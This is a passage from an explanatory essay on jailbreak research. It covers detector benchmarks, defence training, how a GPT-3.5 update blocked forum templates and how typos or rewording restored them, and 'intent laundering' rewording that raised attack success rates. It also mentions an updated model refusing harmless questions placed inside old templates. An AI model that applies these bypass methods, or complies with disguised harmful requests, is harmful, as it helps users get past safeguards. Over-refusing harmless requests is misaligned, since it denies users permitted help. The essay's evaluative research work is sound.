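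The number of training examples also mattered. Just 2,000 from WildJailbreak made a clear difference, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, for the model to respond properly to more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts. Larger sets also contain more combinations of tactics, so this experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

### Training on skills from research papers

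*Adversarial Déjà Vu* introduces Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, which combines entries from the paper's dictionary of skills into new attacks and trains a model to resist them, instead of training on published attacks one by one. The paper reports that this substantially improves resistance to attacks the model hasn't seen, including some that unfold over several messages, while the model still refuses few harmless requests. It also reports that covering more skills is key to this improvement, and that adding data isn't enough.

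If that holds up, it is the strongest evidence here that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations. But the skills came from research papers, so it doesn't show that the model would resist a prompt from a Discord server.

WildJailbreak and the skill dictionary would be a good pair for testing whether defences built on one source hold against the other. A team could train one model on each, with the same number of examples, and attack each model with material from the other's source. If users and researchers share the same tactics, the two models should do about equally well. If the model trained on material from papers failed only against content warnings, for example, that would show that the two groups don't share that tactic.

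Some researchers are trying to train defences without collected attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* examines steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it is answering in order to trigger a refusal. It argues that existing steering methods fail on new attacks because they depend on a fixed set of training attacks. Its own method simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak strategy. The source of the prompts would therefore not matter for training, but it would still matter for testing.

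### Detectors tested on three kinds of attack

A company can also put a detector in front of the model instead of changing the model itself. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five such products on 330 plain harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of them. They also tested general-purpose models such as GPT-4, instructed to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one.

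The BELLS benchmark has 3,557 narrative jailbreaks, which put requests into templates. Some templates come from public collections, and others come from a research method that nests one fictional scene inside another. Another 548 jailbreaks transform the text, such as by encoding the request in Base64 or writing it backwards. The last 60 are PAIR attacks. The narrative group is therefore the closest to community-shared prompts, although some of its templates come from research.

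The *BELLS Leaderboard* from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre where two of the three researchers work, gives some results by group. Most systems caught over 80% of the narrative attacks. Of the systems it names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, catching 94.2%, and Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, caught 79.0%. NVIDIA's NeMo caught 98.3% of the text transformations but only 25.6% of the PAIR attacks. DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose model, caught 51.3% of the PAIR attacks.

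Prompt Guard's results on the other two groups were probably far worse than its narrative score. Mariaccia and colleagues calculate a detector's overall rate on jailbreaks as

0.699N + 0.192T + 0.110P,

where N, T and P are its rates on narrative attacks, text transformations and PAIR. Prompt Guard's overall rate was 54.5%. Its narrative score alone contributes 0.699 × 79.0%, or 55.2%, which leaves nothing for the other two. The calculation is only approximate, because the leaderboard may use slightly different data. (Its PAIR percentages, for instance, aren't possible with exactly 60 attacks.) Still, it suggests a detector that knows the look of a forum template and little else.

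Results on plain requests support the same conclusion. LLM Guard caught 79.9% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of harmful requests that used no tactic. (The paper's main table reverses these figures because its column headings are swapped, as its breakdown by type of harm shows.) It's a little unfair to fault the products sold as jailbreak detectors for ignoring plain requests, but a detector that ignores the request can rely only on the text around it, which an attacker can easily change.

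GPT-4 did much better, catching 86.8% of jailbreaks and 86.6% of plain harmful requests while flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. It had done the first round of labelling for the benchmark, which may have raised its score. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more than specialised training for this task. If so, the source of a detector's training data matters less, since a capable model can identify the harmful request behind a disguise.

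The low scores on PAIR warrant more caution. With 60 attacks, a rate of 25.6% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. PAIR also sometimes makes a request less harmful while disguising it. One of the benchmark's examples asks for a blog post on why gambling addicts might consider payday loans, which a detector could reasonably let through.

Results for the same product can also vary widely between studies. NeMo detected 79.5% of jailbreaks in this benchmark, but when Shen and colleagues put it in front of GPT-3.5, it lowered the average success rate of community templates by only 1.9 percentage points, from 68.5%. Many of their questions were mild, but even for questions about fraud the reduction was only 2.4 points. Both studies used GPT-3.5 inside NeMo, so NeMo's settings or version may explain the difference.

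Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025. *BELLS-O*, a successor to their benchmark, covers 28 systems from 17 providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measures speed and cost as well as detection.

### A detector trained on one month of users' prompts

Piet and colleagues tested whether a single detector transfers over time and between sources. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are dated posts from JailbreakHub. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have sent, using ten templates drawn from JailbreakChat for each day. Half the draws imitate novices, who pick templates in proportion to total votes, and half imitate experienced users, who pick whichever templates are gaining votes fastest.

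The detector is a small Llama model trained on the first month's data. When set to flag one harmless message in a thousand, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the last month. The false-alarm rate has to be low because nearly all traffic is harmless. Even at this setting, a million ordinary messages would produce about a thousand false alarms.

Performance declined slowly, to a 5.5% miss rate after nine months, but this probably understates how fast users' prompts changed. The 3,000 simulated prompts were built from only 76 templates. Since JailbreakChat stopped updating after May, later changes in that part of the data may reflect the popularity of old templates more than the new ones people were writing.

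Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new messages and retrained it on all the data so far, treating its labels as correct. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the version that was never retrained. Retraining with human labels also gave 99.7%.

Self-training works only if the detector recognises most new jailbreaks before it has learned from them. When the team started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, and allowed one false alarm in a hundred, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly less than one that was never updated (98.0%), because the self-trained detector's early mistakes had gone into its training data. The good result with a month of data therefore suggests that users' new templates mostly stayed close to their old ones.

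The detector trained on users' prompts, however, missed most of the researchers' successful attacks. The team combined 24 strings from GCG and 32 from AutoDAN with 50 harmful requests and ran the prompts on an open model. Of the prompts that drew a harmful reply, the detector caught 14% of those with GCG strings and 10% of those with AutoDAN strings.

The GCG result is unsurprising, since nothing in the detector's training data looked like a string of random symbols. The AutoDAN result would be more surprising if the attacks came from the program that evolves DAN templates, because the detector would then have missed variants of prompts it was trained on. The paper attributes the attacks to that program but calls them "suffixes", and elsewhere it cites a different, gradient-based attack also called AutoDAN. It's therefore unclear how much these attacks differed from the forum templates.

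To detect new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests what a prompt does. If a reply seems harmful, a language model separates the request from the text around it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, into that surrounding text and sends them to a small model. If the replies show at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. For the publisher's chatbot, this would mean checking whether the librarian story also makes it reveal the endings of other novels.

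The monitor caught 95.9% of users' successful jailbreaks, compared with 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It flagged about 1% of harmless messages. Most of its misses on the automated attacks came from the separation step, which worked poorly when part of the prompt was nonsense. The monitor also depends on a jailbreak being reusable, so it would miss a prompt written around a single request.

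The monitor's results suggest that attacks from the two sources share an effect even where their text has nothing in common. A defence that detects this effect transfers between sources much better than one based on the text, but it has to let the model answer first and then run ten more queries. Piet and colleagues recommend using it to find new attacks, which people can then add to the detector's training data.

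### How an update stopped old templates

Developers also defend against community prompts by updating their models, and Shen and colleagues measured the effect on three versions of GPT-3.5. Their 55 templates from large groups had an average success rate of 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version. The average fell to 10.3% on the 6 November version, where 39 of the 55 templates worked less than a tenth of the time. The best template's success rate fell from 99.7% in June to 47.7% in November.

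The November version was evidently reacting to the templates rather than to the questions in them. When Shen and colleagues asked the questions without a template, it answered 41.6% of them, about the same as in March. It also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they were put into the templates that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

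The researchers then tried rewording the templates by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model rephrase them, or adding random typos. Typos in 10% of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, while typos in 1% raised it only to 51.7%. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a template's original success rate.

Rewording a jailbreak prompt or adding typos doesn't change its tactic, because the prompt still assigns the same persona and suspends the same rules. Prompts altered this way still worked after the update, so the update must have blocked the best templates largely by their wording.

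The averages are weaker evidence that the defence failed. The best rewording method brought the average success rate to 38.8%, slightly below the 41.6% for plain questions. For a typical template, rewording may only have stopped the known jailbreak from lowering the success rate, without making the tactic work again. OpenAI may have weakened the tactics as well as blocking the texts, and only the strongest templates clearly got through both defences.

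Three of the 129 templates from smaller groups, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time in November without rewording. A prompt that fewer people have seen is less likely to be in a developer's training data or on a blocklist, so testing a model only on famous templates will make it look safer than it is.

### How long a collected prompt stays useful

Defences transferred best from one collection of users' templates to another, and worst when a detector trained on those templates was tested on strings made by programs. The shared-stock view predicts the first result. The second doesn't refute that view, because the detector could have failed on the text alone, but a company still can't rely on shared tactics to protect it. Training on varied combinations, along with harmless prompts in the same style, looks like the best way to make a model respond to the tactic or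 the request.

How long a prompt stays useful depends on what the developer does. The templates worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, but lost most of their effectiveness over the next five months. Since a single update can do this, a tester should treat an unedited public template as out of date whenever the developer releases a new version, until a check shows otherwise.

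Two easy checks help show whether a template still measures how a model handles harmful requests. The first is to put a harmless question into the template. If the model refuses it, the template no longer measures this. A success rate below that of the plain requests is a similar warning, as with the AIM template on Llama 3. The second is to reword the template and compare the results. If the reworded version succeeds much more often, the original was mainly testing whether the model recognised it, and the tactic may still work. If both versions fail and the model answers the harmless question normally, even a template from 2023 is still a useful test, because the model is resisting the tactic and not just the wording.

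## Whether benchmark scores describe real use

A test is unrealistic if it puts a request people wouldn't make into a jailbreak template, even one they still send. The request also affects the score. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the same templates got answers to 90% of questions about political lobbying and 63% of questions about fraud.

### Users' templates with researchers' questions

Most tests that use community-shared prompts take only the template from users. Shen and colleagues tested JailbreakHub's templates with 390 forbidden questions written by GPT-4 rather than with users' own requests. The collection doesn't record what users wanted when they used the templates, so the results can't show how often they got it.

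Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, made a similar hybrid by putting DAN templates in front of requests from HarmBench. WildJailbreak's prompts are even further from users' own messages. Users invented the mined tactics, but each prompt combines two to seven of them drawn at random, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026).

Language models also write many of the plain requests. According to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a chatbot without safety training generated all 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets. For *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed harmful questions that Wikipedia pages could answer. The full version has 987 questions. This method is cheap, lets researchers deliberately cover each type of harm and exposes nobody's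 private messages. But the model has no project or earlier conversation to draw on, so its questions tend to leave out the background that a person would include.

Benchmark prompts are shorter on average than real users' messages. The HarmBench requests used in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* averaged 18 tokens, and its WildJailbreak prompts averaged 142. Users' messages in WildChat averaged 296, although a few very long ones raise that figure considerably.

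Some tests use requests written by real users. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ToxicChat, which has 10,166 labelled samples from people's conversations with Vicuna. This makes it a realistic test of a filter for Vicuna's users. Its measures include the share of jailbreaks that a detector catches, but not how often a model complies.

### What users ask for

Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity tools on WildChat, and 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies were flagged by at least one of them. One of the tools, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 5.93% of turns for sexual content, 0.79% for violence, 0.70% for harassment, 0.14% for hate and 0.05% for self-harm.

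Those are the only five categories in the breakdown, and the other tool's categories are mostly kinds of insult, threat and obscenity. Neither tool has a category for malware, fraud or drugs. Both could therefore miss a polite request for a phishing email, so the figures can't show how common sexual requests are compared with requests for help with crime. Sexual requests do far outnumber violent or hateful ones in the figures, and a test with equal numbers of each would not reflect that.

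The jailbreaks people copied into WildChat were also often sexual. Three of the seven most prominent have openly erotic names (Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan) and account for 6,470 of the 9,845 uses, or about two-thirds. They succeeded between 62% and 68% of the time, compared with 16% for "Do Anything Now" (DAN). However, Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever a toxicity tool flagged the reply, which is much more likely for an erotic story than for a calm explanation of how to commit fraud. DAN's low rate may therefore reflect what people asked with it as much as how well it worked.

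Role-play is even more prominent on social chatbots, which people use for company. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, built a test from 609 Korean conversations with Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a female college student that became popular in early 2021. Users had posted screenshots of the conversations on a fan forum. Annotators labelled each one by the user's apparent purpose:

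| Purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No test, just casual conversation | 300 |
| Technical tests | 109 |
| Asking about social issues to see the reaction | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

"Taming" means shaping the chatbot's responses to suit the user, often in sexual ways. It has no close equivalent in HarmBench, because the user wants a certain kind of relationship rather than forbidden information. An attack success rate also measures it poorly, since there may be no single reply at which the attack succeeds.

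*RICoTA* describes its material as dialogues that capture jailbreak attempts, but the annotators found no testing purpose in nearly half of them. The annotators agreed moderately on purposes (a kappa of 0.604) across the original 639 conversations, from which Choi and colleagues later removed 30 disputed ones. GPT-4's label for the purpose matched the human one only 38% of the time, and it often labelled conversations as tests when people had labelled them as chat. The forum's users also chose which screenshots to post, presumably favouring funny or shocking ones, so the collection is good evidence that taming happens but can't show how often.

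Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on requests closer to those in most benchmarks. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, they used language models to find 14,727 English prompts about digital security and privacy in the newer, larger WildChat log, then read 450 of them. Thirty-one of the 450 (6.9%) were harmful or offensive. Nine of those targeted a person, nine a computer system and six an online platform's rules.

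Many of the logged requests were much milder than a typical benchmark request. One user wanted to open a private browsing window that an employer had disabled, and another wanted to learn about a contact without the contact knowing. Other users gave a respectable reason, such as one who wanted to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) for "educational purposes". A benchmark would normally treat that reason as a tactic to get help with the botnet, but in a log it might be true.

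Kim and colleagues read 50 prompts from each of nine categories, however common each category was, so the 6.9% isn't the harmful share of users' security questions. They had also left out conversations flagged as toxic, prompts over 7,000 characters and prompts with known jailbreak openings. These exclusions suited a study of security advice but removed much of what a jailbreak researcher would look for.

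Realistic requests are also harder to score. The researchers sent a selection of the prompts to five current models ten times each and had three language models judge the replies. The judges' verdicts on Llama 4 differed for requests to get round platform restrictions, such as a school's website filter. GPT-5.5 faulted it in five runs out of ten, Gemini 3.1 faulted it in three and Claude Opus 4.7 faulted it in one. Reasonable people might also disagree about a school filter. Benchmark builders avoid such disagreements by choosing requests that almost everyone would refuse, which makes the benchmarks somewhat less realistic.

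### Trigger words and near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that this choice makes models look safer than they are. They found that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught", which make it obvious that the request is harmful. A model could learn to refuse requests containing these phrases without learning much about what makes a request harmful.

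To test this, they had GPT-5.1 restate each request in harmless-sounding language, often in an invented setting, while trying to preserve what it asked for. Averaged over ten models, the original AdvBench requests had an attack success rate of 3.86% and the original HarmBench requests 10.55%. After the rewording, the rates were 87.54% and 79.10%. On StrongREJECT, a third set of requests that they hadn't used to design the method, the rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

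The rewording also changed how the models ranked. On HarmBench's original wording, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safest, each with an attack success rate of 0.5%. After the rewording they had the two highest rates, 89% and 83%. Someone choosing a model by its original score could have picked one of the two most vulnerable to a change of wording.

The experiment doesn't prove that trigger words caused all of the earlier refusals. Moving a request into an invented setting is itself a jailbreak tactic, like role-play and fiction. If a user describes an imaginary kingdom where a novel is a true story and asks the publisher's chatbot how it ends, the chatbot might answer because of the invented setting, not because the request avoids the word "spoiler". Rewording the requests without changing the setting would separate the two effects, but the reported averages combine them.

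GPT-5.1 also judged the replies, so its judgments may have been biased in favor of prompts it had written itself. The scoring rules were stricter for reworded requests, where a reply had to be both unsafe and of practical use, than for original requests, where it only had to be unsafe. This offset little of any bias, because the judge rated at least 98% of the unsafe replies as practical on average. Still, the bias would have to be extreme to explain a rise of nearly 70 percentage points or more, so the low scores on the original wording are a poor guide to what happens when someone rewords the request.

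The claim about near-duplicates holds for AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the requests were in meaning and found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-duplicate at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. When they removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207, while HarmBench kept all 200 of its standard requests. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* independently removed duplicates at 0.85 from a pool of several sets, which left 360 requests from AdvBench and again all 200 from HarmBench. The two studies disagree about how repetitive AdvBench is, probably because they measured similarity differently, but both found HarmBench far less repetitive.

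The seven copied jailbreaks in WildChat show that users often repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter treat duplication as unrealistic, on the assumption that real attacks are unusual and carefully made. Duplicates do affect a benchmark's average, though, because each copy gives the same request more weight. If AdvBench contains twenty versions of one request that a model always refuses, they lower the average attack success rate about as much as twenty different refused requests would.

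The argument in *Intent Laundering* is weakest in its account of real attackers. The paper says that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use such overt language. It cites earlier work to support its description of real attacks, and it compares duplication against a set of school maths problems rather than a sample of attacks.

Evidence from users suggests that Golchin and Wetter's claim that real attackers disguise their requests is too broad. One user who wanted a botnet asked for it by name. Of the 46 novices whom Yu and colleagues asked to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, 39 began by requesting one directly. Toxicity tools flagged a tenth of the messages in WildChat based on their wording, but these tools are much worse at finding disguised requests, so the logs probably exaggerate how blunt people are. Skilled attackers may well write as Golchin and Wetter describe. A realistic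 test would need both blunt and disguised requests, but nobody has measured how common each kind is in real use.

### How the mix of tactics changes the score

Those proportions can decide the result even when every individual measurement is right. Suppose the publisher tests its chatbot against three families of tactic. Role-play gets it to reveal the novel's ending 5% of the time, excuses 10% and ciphers 60%. If each family i makes up a share wᵢ of the test and succeeds at a rate sᵢ, the overall score is

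w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃.

Suppose role-play prompts succeed 5% of the time, excuses 10% and ciphers 60%. A benchmark with equal shares of each has an average success rate of 25%. If 90% of users' attempts are role-play, 9% are excuses and 1% are ciphers, their average success rate is 6%. An attacker who knows that ciphers work best, and uses only those, succeeds 60% of the time.

The table compares this chatbot, A, with a second one, B, on which each family works 10% of the time. All the numbers are invented.

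| How the families are combined | A | B | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 10% | How well does the chatbot resist these families if each matters equally? |
| Users' mix (90/9/1) | 6% | 10% | What share of users' current jailbreak attempts would succeed? |
| Most successful family only | 60% | 10% | How often would an attacker succeed by choosing the best of these families? |

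A is safer than B on the second question and much less safe on the other two. All the figures are correct, but a report that gives only one of them and calls it "the attack success rate" encourages readers to apply it to the wrong question. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer come from comparing measurements of different things.

Giving each family an equal share is also a choice, and a slightly odd one, because the score depends on how the tester divides attacks into families. Splitting ciphers into Morse code and Base64, each with a 60% success rate, would make four families and raise A's score from 25% to about 34% without any change to the chatbot.

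The users' mix is the natural choice for estimating everyday harm, but it can change quickly. If users learned that ciphers worked on A, and ciphers rose from 1% of attempts to 10% by replacing role-play, A's score would go from 6% to about 11%. The mix also doesn't account for how harmful each success is. In a million attempts, ciphers would account for only 6,000 of A's 60,000 successes, but those might include most of the requests that could lead to serious injury. The worst case covers only the families that somebody thought to test, and an attacker with several tries could succeed more than 60% of the time.

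The same effect appears in WildChat. The average success rate of the seven copied jailbreaks is 55% if each prompt counts equally and 52% if each use counts equally. Weighting each prompt by its number of users gives 44%, because DAN, the least successful of the seven, had the most users. People who used Narotica did so about 18 times each, compared with about four for DAN, so a few enthusiasts strongly influence any figure based on uses.

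### Users' tactics and distilled attacks

The mix of prompts in a benchmark depends on how it was built. WildJailbreak uses real users' tactics but combines them at random, so it doesn't reproduce how often people use each combination. JBDistill, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Jailbreak Distillation*, starts from attack programs and selects prompts by how well they succeed.

JBDistill runs several attack programs, including TAP and PAP, on 200 HarmBench requests against four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts. A selection rule then picks 500 of them, for example those that broke the most models. Testers can send the same 500 prompts to any other model, which takes less compute and is fairer than running a separate search against each one.

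Zhang and colleagues judge benchmarks by three criteria. Effectiveness is the average success rate over a range of models. Separability is the share of model pairs whose scores clearly differ, meaning their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Diversity covers how many of the original requests appear in the test and how many lead to at least one success. The table shows effectiveness and separability for tests in which the attacker sends a single message.

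| Test | Effectiveness | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| DAN templates with HarmBench requests | 27.4% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| JBDistill, prompts picked at random | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| JBDistill, most successful prompts | 81.8% | 71.1% |

JBDistill's lead comes from selecting its most successful prompts. When picked at random, its prompts succeeded less often than WildJailbreak's, which suggests that tactics from users can compete with recent attack programs. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different requests. Selection raised JBDistill's success rate by almost 29 points, but it also removed 45 of the 200 requests from the test and made models harder to tell apart, since most of the selected prompts broke most of the models. A different rule, which first picks the best prompt for each request, kept all 200 requests and still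 had a success rate of 80.3%.

The three criteria don't include realism. Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark with low effectiveness is unreliable because it reveals few weaknesses. That makes sense for a tool meant to find weaknesses, but a test that perfectly matched users' traffic would also get a low score if models handled that traffic well, and the low score would then be correct. The 81.8% is closer to the worst-case figure in the invented example than to the figure for the users' mix, so it doesn't mean that four in five jailbreak attempts succeed in practice.

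JBDistill's main advantage is that testers can rebuild it when old prompts stop working. *Jailbreak Distillation* reports that a new version with none of the original prompts ranked ten models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement). WildJailbreak depends on chat logs, which researchers can't produce on demand. Testers could combine the two approaches, because JBDistill can also use templates such as DAN as a source of prompts. They could then choose prompts to match the mix of tactics in a recent chat log, if one existed.

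### The people behind a chat log

A chat log reflects the service that collected it as well as the people who used it. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, about 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. The gap between WildChat and ShareGPT isn't surprising, since people chose which ShareGPT conversations to make public, while WildChat recorded everything. A benchmark builder's estimate of the share of harmful requests from users could therefore differ almost fortyfold depending on which log they used.

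WildChat's users weren't typical either. Zhao and colleagues hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared the link on several Reddit forums. Users in the United States, Russia and China supplied 47% of the conversations, and only 53% of the messages were in English. A bank's chatbot, or the publisher's, would have very different users. A company's own traffic is its most realistic source of data, but outsiders can't check it unless the company shares it.

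Sharing real conversations raises problems of privacy and consent. WildChat's users had to agree to the collection of their chats, and then to publication, before they could use the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages, scrambled users' IP addresses, and gave locations no more precise than a state. They conclude that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, but they acknowledge that researchers could use the scrambled addresses and browser details to link one person's conversations. Somebody who mentions a small town in one chat and a rare job in another could then be identifiable without giving a name.

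A user's consent doesn't cover other people in the conversation, such as the contact whom one user in Kim and colleagues' sample wanted to investigate. The Luda users did publish their conversations voluntarily, but for other fans rather than for a permanent dataset. Choi and colleagues warn that the dialogues contain identifying information and hate speech, and they plan to put a disclaimer on the release.

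A clear warning that chats may become public is fair to users, but it keeps away people planning serious misuse. Collecting chats without a warning would give a more accurate picture of real use but would be much harder to defend. One compromise is to keep the purpose of a real request and remove details that identify the person who made it. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, tries to do this with material from Reddit. Rewriting users' jailbreaks this way would protect the people who wrote them, but the half of the prompt that was supposed to come from users would then be in a researcher's words.
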